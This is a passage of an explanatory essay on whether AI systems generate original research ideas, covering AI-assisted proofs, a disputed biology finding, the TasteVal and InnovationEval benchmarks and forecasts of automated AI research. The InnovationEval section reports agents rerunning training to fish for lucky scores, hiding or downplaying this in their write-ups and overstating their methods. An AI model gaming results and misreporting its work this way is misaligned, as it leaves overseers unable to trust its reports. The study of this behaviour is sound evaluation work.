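Tong and colleagues addressed part of this problem with pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member. Training still improved the judge's accuracy, so the judge had learned more than who was famous. They acknowledge that citations can miss work whose influence comes late. The disruption index would not solve this, since it also depends on later citations.

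Researchers' use of language models creates a newer problem. If many of them ask the same models what to work on, later papers will contain the models' suggestions. A backtest would then count a match as foresight when the researchers had followed the model's advice. A generator trained to predict citations could strengthen this effect by steering people toward already popular topics.

*IdeaTaste* acknowledges that models helped to write some of its 2026 papers, but argues that releasing a paper is still a human decision. That is reasonable if the aim is to record what people chose to pursue, but it does not show whether a person or a model had the idea first. Evaluators could ask authors whether a model suggested their topic, or they could test models trained only on older text against papers from before chatbots were common. The low match rates in *IdeaTaste* suggest that researchers were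 not yet following these particular models' suggestions on a large scale.

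## What do solved open problems show?

A backtest gives no credit for an idea that nobody else would have had, whereas a famous open problem tests for ideas that other people tried and failed to find. Solving one is also unusually good evidence because experts had agreed that the answer mattered before any AI system attempted it, so nobody has to estimate its value afterward. So many experts had looked for an answer that an earlier solution is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In mathematics, a program can also check the answer, so its correctness does not depend on a panel's opinions.

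The usual checker is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, but it does not check whether the formal theorem means what people say it means. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) summarizes four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recommends asking about any AI-generated Lean proof. Does the theorem written in Lean mean the same as the one in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Does it really prove the theorem as written in Lean? And does it depend on a bug in the kernel?

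### A number-theory answer to a geometry question

The new idea is easiest to locate in the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid of the right scale gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, so the exponent falls toward 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must fall toward 1 for every arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

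The grid's points can be written as Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers. The grid does well because some distances between these points occur in many directions. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so every point in an endless grid has 16 others at distance √65. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems from infinite class field towers, a construction in algebraic number theory. Mathematicians had studied these towers for decades but had not applied them to this problem.

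The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes two mathematicians whom OpenAI had consulted. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to this standard, and Daniel Litt of Toronto called the result the only interesting one AI had so far produced autonomously. However, according to *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, mathematicians picked the counterexample out of a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote the argument as a short proof. Their rewrite made the idea, which was already in the transcript, easier to see.

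### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of them, apart from a well-understood series, lie on a single vertical line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, which covers both Riemann's proposal and a generalization of it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also found no errors.

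*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March remark by Terence Tao of UCLA. Mathematicians value the problem partly because they expected solving it to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make one of these sums exceed the limit, so no zero can lie there. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left.

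The estimate contains the most surprising idea. It descends from a method by Sergei Stepanov for counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system:

1. Build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, with each zero repeated at least m times.
2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats.
3. The equation therefore has at most d/m solutions.

If a polynomial has degree 100 and each zero occurs five times, there are at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so the method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude imitated the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, an established tool that turns one highly symmetric function into another. According to Alpöge, Claude proposed that a sum over numbers up to X needs about √X lifts, or about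 1,000 for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this step alone to astonish other mathematicians.

Much of the rest is existing theory. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao found on a first look that it used much of the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures connecting number theory with the study of symmetry.

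It is also hard to say how much of the idea was Claude's. Alpöge had guided the model for months and told it to combine two ideas from a simpler setting. He had also recognized a version of Stepanov's method, without the repeats, in a result that OpenAI released. He says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits from this account, but he gave up some credit by telling it.

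### Extracting an argument that people can read

Nobody yet understands the whole proof. Alpöge released only the Lean code, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Others soon began to produce something shorter. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems, and Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to compress the code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the final steps.

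| Version | Date in 2026 | Form | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude | November 20 | 17 million lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Rubinstein, second version | November 22 | 265 pages of prose | Thirteen hypotheses |
| Sernau and colleagues | November 25 | 76,000 lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Holtz | December 2 | A short paper | An arithmetic bound |

Sernau's version is over 200 times shorter than the original and passed the same kinds of checks, so most of the original's length was unnecessary. But both prose versions leave the hard estimate unproved. People can now read how the estimate leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but they can't read a full account of why the estimate holds, which is the part with the most surprising idea.

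Three mathematicians have proposed an open online collaboration to finish the work on the proof. Torres lists its four goals: to coordinate the checking and simplification, to produce a readable proof, to sort out the related literature, and to study the new mathematics. The third goal matters most for judging originality, which requires comparing each step with earlier work. In late November, Williams thought it was impossible to say whether the proof contained ideas that would be useful elsewhere.

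### Correct but not properly credited

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, a proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee kept the material private during its review and had released all of it by November 25.

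Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* but found two shortcomings. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. OpenAI had also not properly credited the earlier work the construction rests on.

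Lean could not have caught the second problem, the missing credit, because it checks whether a step is valid, not where it came from. A correct proof can therefore be largely new or mostly borrowed. The model did add something, since nobody had completed the proof before, but a reader who trusted the write-up would have overestimated its contribution.

The problem extends beyond one proof. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps required new ideas and which were already well known. Huiberts complains that OpenAI spread 372 results over 719 files without appropriate attribution. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite other mathematicians to help fix the write-ups, including their incomplete citations.

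The written proof may not be the one that Lean checked. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, is an example. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that its Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Someone looking for the new idea in the written proof could therefore be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

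### When "open" only means that nobody has found the paper

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which was useful but produced no new solutions. Weil deleted his post.

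The later claim about Problem 333 failed for the same reason. In the Google DeepMind project of January 2026, nine of the 13 answers were already in the literature. The label "open" is much stronger evidence that a problem is unsolved when many people have studied it, as with the Riemann hypothesis, than when few have.

Even a famous problem can have an unpublished solution. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft. If it had been correct, Alpöge and Claude would not have been the first to prove the hypothesis, although their argument could still have contained new ideas.

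AI can also give several people the same idea at once. Scientific American describes two teams that submitted proofs of the same quantum cryptography result on the same day. Both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. The coincidence makes it more believable that the model supplied them, although the teams also worked in the same field, with the same literature.

### Does solving a problem prove understanding?

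In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. They accept that language models can solve major problems, but call this "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. The signatories fear that companies racing to announce answers will skip this work and leave out citations.

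*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) makes a similar point about proofs that nobody understands. Sanderson wants mathematicians to give academic credit for new "motivated explanations", as they have for proofs of open problems.

Solving an open problem may not show that an AI system had a new insight, because the link between solutions and insights comes from human solvers. People have limited time, so they usually need a new insight to solve a problem that no one else could. A system that can try huge numbers of known techniques might solve the same problem without producing much that others can reuse.

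Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but rejects its ranking of goals. While some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means. On that view, a solution is valuable in its own right. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models but has never paid him.

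In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully understood, and that machine-checked proofs add to their tools. He adds that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is also a discovery. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, points out that universities have long rewarded the number of papers, so mathematicians should examine their own incentives too.

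Nguyen's last point is also a reason not to treat every solution as a sign of ingenuity. If enough computing power can solve a problem, we can infer less about the idea behind the solution from the problem's reputation for difficulty. Still, a proof that nobody had found before must contain at least one step, or combination of steps, that nobody had used that way. The unit distance disproof clearly meets this standard, because specialists can name the connection and explain why it works. They can also name a striking step in the Riemann proof, but it will take longer to learn how much else in it is new.

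### A disputed discovery in molecular biology

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new molecular biology laboratory had made its first discovery. Claude agents there read the literature and propose hypotheses, which human scientists test. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, after 21 hours a system of 950 agents picked out a repeating pattern of DNA near an enzyme that biologists already knew. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

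Some biologists objected. One wrote that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, in a widely shared post that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed. The history of CRISPR supports this objection. Researchers described its repeats in 1987, but nobody turned the system into a gene-editing tool until 2012. Critics also pointed to earlier research and accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

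The dispute is partly about what counts as a "discovery". A previously undescribed pattern is new even if it isn't important, and narrowing millions of sequences down to a promising one can save biologists time even if the pattern turns out not to matter. But nobody had posed this problem in advance, so there was no agreement about how valuable an answer would be. It would take experiments to find out what the enzyme and the repeats do. The article also reports a broader objection that naming an AI system as the discoverer is misleading, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools.

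### What the successes leave out

People chose and stated all the famous problems. A solution therefore shows that a system can find a new method, but not that it can find a question worth asking. Finding such questions was the models' main weakness in SnyderBench. The systems also had decades of partial results that showed which approaches had failed.

Failed attempts may go unreported. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began working on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, had been solved. OpenAI aimed a new internal model at the remaining problems, used roughly 10,000 agents, and spent millions of dollars on the solution it announced a week later.

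As with the accepted AI-written papers, one success shows that a system can produce a new idea, but not how often it does so. In January 2026, the Google DeepMind team did report its total, with four new solutions from 700 conjectures, a success rate of 0.6%. Later models are much stronger, but measuring the improvement would require the same kind of total.

Most fields also have no proof checker. A biologist has to run an experiment, which can take months and may give an ambiguous result, and in political science, experts may disagree about what would count as an answer. Mathematics also lets an AI system easily check its own attempts and discard the failures. AI agents did best under similar conditions in the execution studies, so success on open problems may overstate how well the same systems would do elsewhere.

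## Do these measurements help forecast automated AI research?

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on when AI systems will take over AI research, because better AI could then help build even better AI. That research involves writing code, but also choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results, an ability forecasters call research taste. Taste matters most when computing power is scarce. A company with a fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of experiments, however quickly its models write code, so it needs to learn more from each one.

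Two tests from October 2026 measured parts of this ability, and their results seem to conflict. The best model did better than human experts in one test, but in the other, two leading models achieved far smaller gains than a single human idea did.

### Research taste in a forecasting model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027, simulates three milestones:

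1. **Automated coder.** AI can replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. **Superhuman AI researcher.** AI has the taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI research.
3. **Superintelligence.** AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over a typical professional, at nearly all mental tasks.

The forecast for the first milestone extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. After that, taste matters more and more. Faster coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The model's central equation is:

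research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding and computing power. If taste doubles, the same experiments produce twice as much progress.

In a "taste-only singularity", improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the one before. Two quantities decide whether this happens. The first, m, is how many times taste doubles when effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software) doubles. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When software efficiency doubles, the effort needed to keep up the same rate of progress doubles β times. With coding and computing power held constant, each doubling of research speed takes this many times as long as the last:

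2^(β/m − 1)

If β is 1 and m is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows. If m is 2 instead, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates.

In the model's median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. By this formula, taste would have to improve about 26% faster to reach the tipping point. But the uncertainty was wide, and 38% of simulations produced a taste-only singularity. In 2025 the group had no direct measurements of how quickly AI's taste was improving, so it estimated the rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

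### TasteVal: taste as saved computing power

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set out to measure taste directly. They work at P-Zero Research, and three of the people behind the AI Futures Model supported the design. To separate taste from coding skill, they split the work between two agents:

- **The Researcher** is the model under test. It describes experiments and interprets the results, but it cannot write or run experiment code.
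- **The Coder** is always Claude Opus 4.8. It carries out each experiment and reports the results without suggesting what to try next.

The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The team keeps these tasks secret so that models can't learn them in training, but it published one unused task as an example. In that task, the Researcher picks 500 million word fragments from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and tries to make a small model trained on them predict text as well as possible. Each attempt can use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 hours within a 120-hour limit.

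Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits as the models and with the same Coder. They had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Each of the 20 models made six attempts per task, and its score is the average of all its attempts, so the comparison favors the experts.

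Jaffe and Sherburn express taste as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score / chip hours the model needs to reach it

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a given score divided by the time the model took to reach it. The score used is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert reached in 10, the multiplier is 0.25. For models far from the experts' level, the team compares them with another model and converts the result.

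This table shows some of the results. A final score of 0 matches a deliberately weak submission, and 1 matches the best expert.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
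| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best experts. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies enormously between them, so Opus 5.5's true advantage could be as small as 15%.

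Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), a rate equivalent to 16-fold growth in a year.

### Why final scores show no such break

The models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without a statistically significant change in December 2025. The way the team computes the two measures probably explains the difference. Early in a project, an expert's score rises quickly, but later gains take much longer. This example uses invented numbers:

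| Model's final score after 40 hours | Time the expert needs to match it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 hours | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 4 hours | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 12 hours | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 40 hours | 1.00 |

The multiplier only doubles between the first two rows, where the score rises 2.5-fold, but more than triples between the last two, where the score rises by a quarter. The multiplier can therefore suddenly accelerate as models approach the experts' level, even if their final scores improve steadily.

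The real results follow this pattern. From o1 to GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the multiplier 1.7-fold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose 1.6-fold and the multiplier more than eightfold.

The final scores may also have had a small break that the test was too weak to confirm. The strongest sign of a break falls on the same date, but chance alone would produce a sign that strong about 12% of the time.

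Recent models reach an expert's result with much less computing power, which matters most to a forecaster who expects computing power to limit research. But they do not end up far beyond that result, which matters more to someone asking whether AI will find results that people would have missed.

### Winning without inventing anything

The team also had a language model with web search sort 540 final submissions from the models into four classes by originality: *tuned* (a known recipe with adjusted settings), *composed* (a new combination of known parts), *modified* (a known part with a changed structure) and *invented* (a part that does not exist in the literature). None of the submissions fell into the *invented* class, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

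The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The models therefore matched or beat people at research that did not require new parts, at least within 40 chip hours. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend may slow if further progress depends on new ideas.

The tasks were also harder when the team withheld the scores and did not tell the models how it would compute them. On four tasks changed this way, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely, and the experts in the comparison could see their scores. But real research often lacks a clear score, so the 2.3 for Opus 5.5 may be too high for ordinary work.

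### InnovationEval: matching one human invention

InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, requires an AI agent to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that improves a model after it has learned to predict text. The agent also has to write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

The human standard was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose it because neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper. The two agents had no internet access, and each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 chip hours, 75 times the budget in TasteVal.

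Owen and Bye report that, on a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method slowed training, and it achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain when Epoch AI compared results after similar running times and excluded gains from lucky reruns. Even that improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that had done little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had built on. A company that relied on such reports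 would have to check each one, which would use up some of the time automation saved.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper, so for them the task tested execution more than invention. Astra rebuilt part of SDPO without crediting the source and got the highest score. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully solved the task. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

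InnovationEval is so far based on one paper, and SDPO may be unusually hard to match. The comparison also uses a human success and leaves out researchers who looked for a better technique and failed. No human team tried the task with the same budget. The result therefore shows that these agents could not reliably produce an advance of this size, but not how often people would.

### Reconciling the two tests

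The tests hold different things fixed and use different human standards.

| | TasteVal | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and score | Given | Given |
| Who writes the code | Claude Opus 4.8 every time | The model under test |
| Budget | 40 chip hours | 3,000 chip hours |
| Human standard | The best of at least two experts | A published invention |
| What counts | Computing power needed to reach a score | Share of the invention's gain |
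| Role of known methods | Enough to beat the experts | Gave a small gain |

The headline results also come from different models. Sol scored 0.59 on TasteVal, so it was behind the human standard in both tests. The 2.3 came from Opus 5.5, and Owen and Bye do not report a result for that model.

Newer models may do better on InnovationEval, but the age of the models cannot fully explain the results. Fable 5.1 beat the experts on TasteVal and still failed to reproduce a technique that was probably covered in its training data.

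The separate Coder does not seem to explain this, even though it spares the Researcher from programming. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 with a separate Coder. Coding was apparently not a major obstacle on small tasks, although it may be on larger ones.

The different human standards probably matter more. TasteVal's experts had 40 chip hours and mostly combined known methods, while SDPO was a successful new technique. Similarly, in the blind comparisons of ideas, AI did well against proposals people wrote on request and badly against a leading scholar's research questions.

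The tests also differ in how much a lucky result helps. TasteVal's final score comes from data that the Researcher never sees, which removes much of the benefit of luck. The best human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. This did little harm on TasteVal, where the scoring has little noise, but it could be a serious weakness in research with less reliable measurements.

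Neither test covers all of research taste, because both supply the problem and let the model learn from results. In the test by Baig and colleagues, models had to choose between written proposals without running anything, and even the best model's choices were barely distinguishable from guessing.

### What companies report about themselves

AI companies can also measure how much of their own research AI already does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

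Anthropic's own models rated the work and may have scored it too highly, as the InnovationEval agents did with their own results. The percentage also depends on how the company divides the work into pieces and how much each piece counts.

The share of work an AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose the 26% were a share of researchers' time, and Claude did that part instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. It would speed up further only if AI also helped people with the remaining work.

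METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

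Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material was confidential and could help its competitors.

Small differences in wording can matter too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

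According to Globaia, METR found that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. This fits the arithmetic above, since the work Claude led could not have doubled the pace by itself.

Staff surveys can't replace these measurements. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's earlier use of one because of its sample size and framing, and because people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them.

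Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking automation task by task. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, but its entries are too broad for AI research. Epoch AI's version lists over 60 tasks in six categories and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks under close direction, and at level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request.

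Such a list could show that AI leads in writing experiment code while people still choose the experiments, a difference that is not visible in a single figure such as 26%. Epoch AI concedes that its first ratings are subjective. It is also unclear which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply, and future AI systems may not work through the same steps as people.

### Are ideas the bottleneck?

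The researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than having ideas, and engineering has since changed faster. If code is easy to produce and good ideas are scarce, further progress in coding will add little to AI research. The studies that carried out AI-generated ideas give this view some support. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did all the engineering but struggled when their first ideas failed, and the society of 936 agents introduced few new concepts.

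Anthropic argues that a shortage of ideas would not prevent acceleration, The Decoder reports, because major breakthroughs come years apart and most progress in between is incremental "perspiration", which AI increasingly does. TasteVal partly supports this argument, since both models and experts made progress without inventing any new parts. So does the finding that AI agents using rather ordinary methods beat human ideas for reducing misbehavior in small models.

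Others think execution or computing power is the tighter limit. InnovationEval gives the most direct evidence on execution. Fable 5 failed even when it had the SDPO paper, so it lacked something besides the idea, at least on this task.

Computing power is a limit because many experiments have to happen one after another. A researcher who must see one result before planning the next experiment gains little from a second chip. TasteVal's multiplier measures this kind of sequential work. A model with a multiplier of 2 finishes in half the time on one chip, but it might not do as well with half a chip and the full time.

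More thinking may replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it needed less computing power by an estimated factor of 1.38, but cost 53% more. The interval for that factor (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no reduction in computing power.

The two views are compatible, because taste is most valuable when computing power is scarce. Current evidence suggests that AI can speed up incremental research without producing original ideas. Whether that would keep progress accelerating depends on how much incremental work can still achieve, which neither test measured.

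### Which measurements would change a forecast?

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, using parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had chosen in August 2026. One of the model's inputs is how much taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Kokotajlo's parameters assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points on the index, but on TasteVal it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

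| Forecast | Taste doubles every 8 points | Taste doubles every 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |

Changing this one parameter therefore brings the median forward by 1.6 years. Using the older trend would push it back, because before December 2025 the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points. The forecast depends heavily on whether the recent trend continues, and that trend covers less than a year.

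A change in computing power or staffing can matter as much. Jaffe and Sherburn also used their result in Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could keep speeding up its own progress. With research fully automated, progress sustained itself for most of the values that Cunningham's team considers plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

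The date of the first milestone, the automated coder, is more sensitive to whether AI's progress toward longer coding tasks speeds up by itself. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model for depending too much on this assumption. Changing that one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model does not separate taste from engineering, so there is no obvious way to use TasteVal's result in it.

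These calculations do not directly use the novelty measurements from earlier sections, which are most relevant to one of the assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn openly assume that the parts of taste they did not measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the parts they did. If AI's choice of problems improves more slowly, as the choice of questions did in SnyderBench, the dates in the right-hand column are too early.
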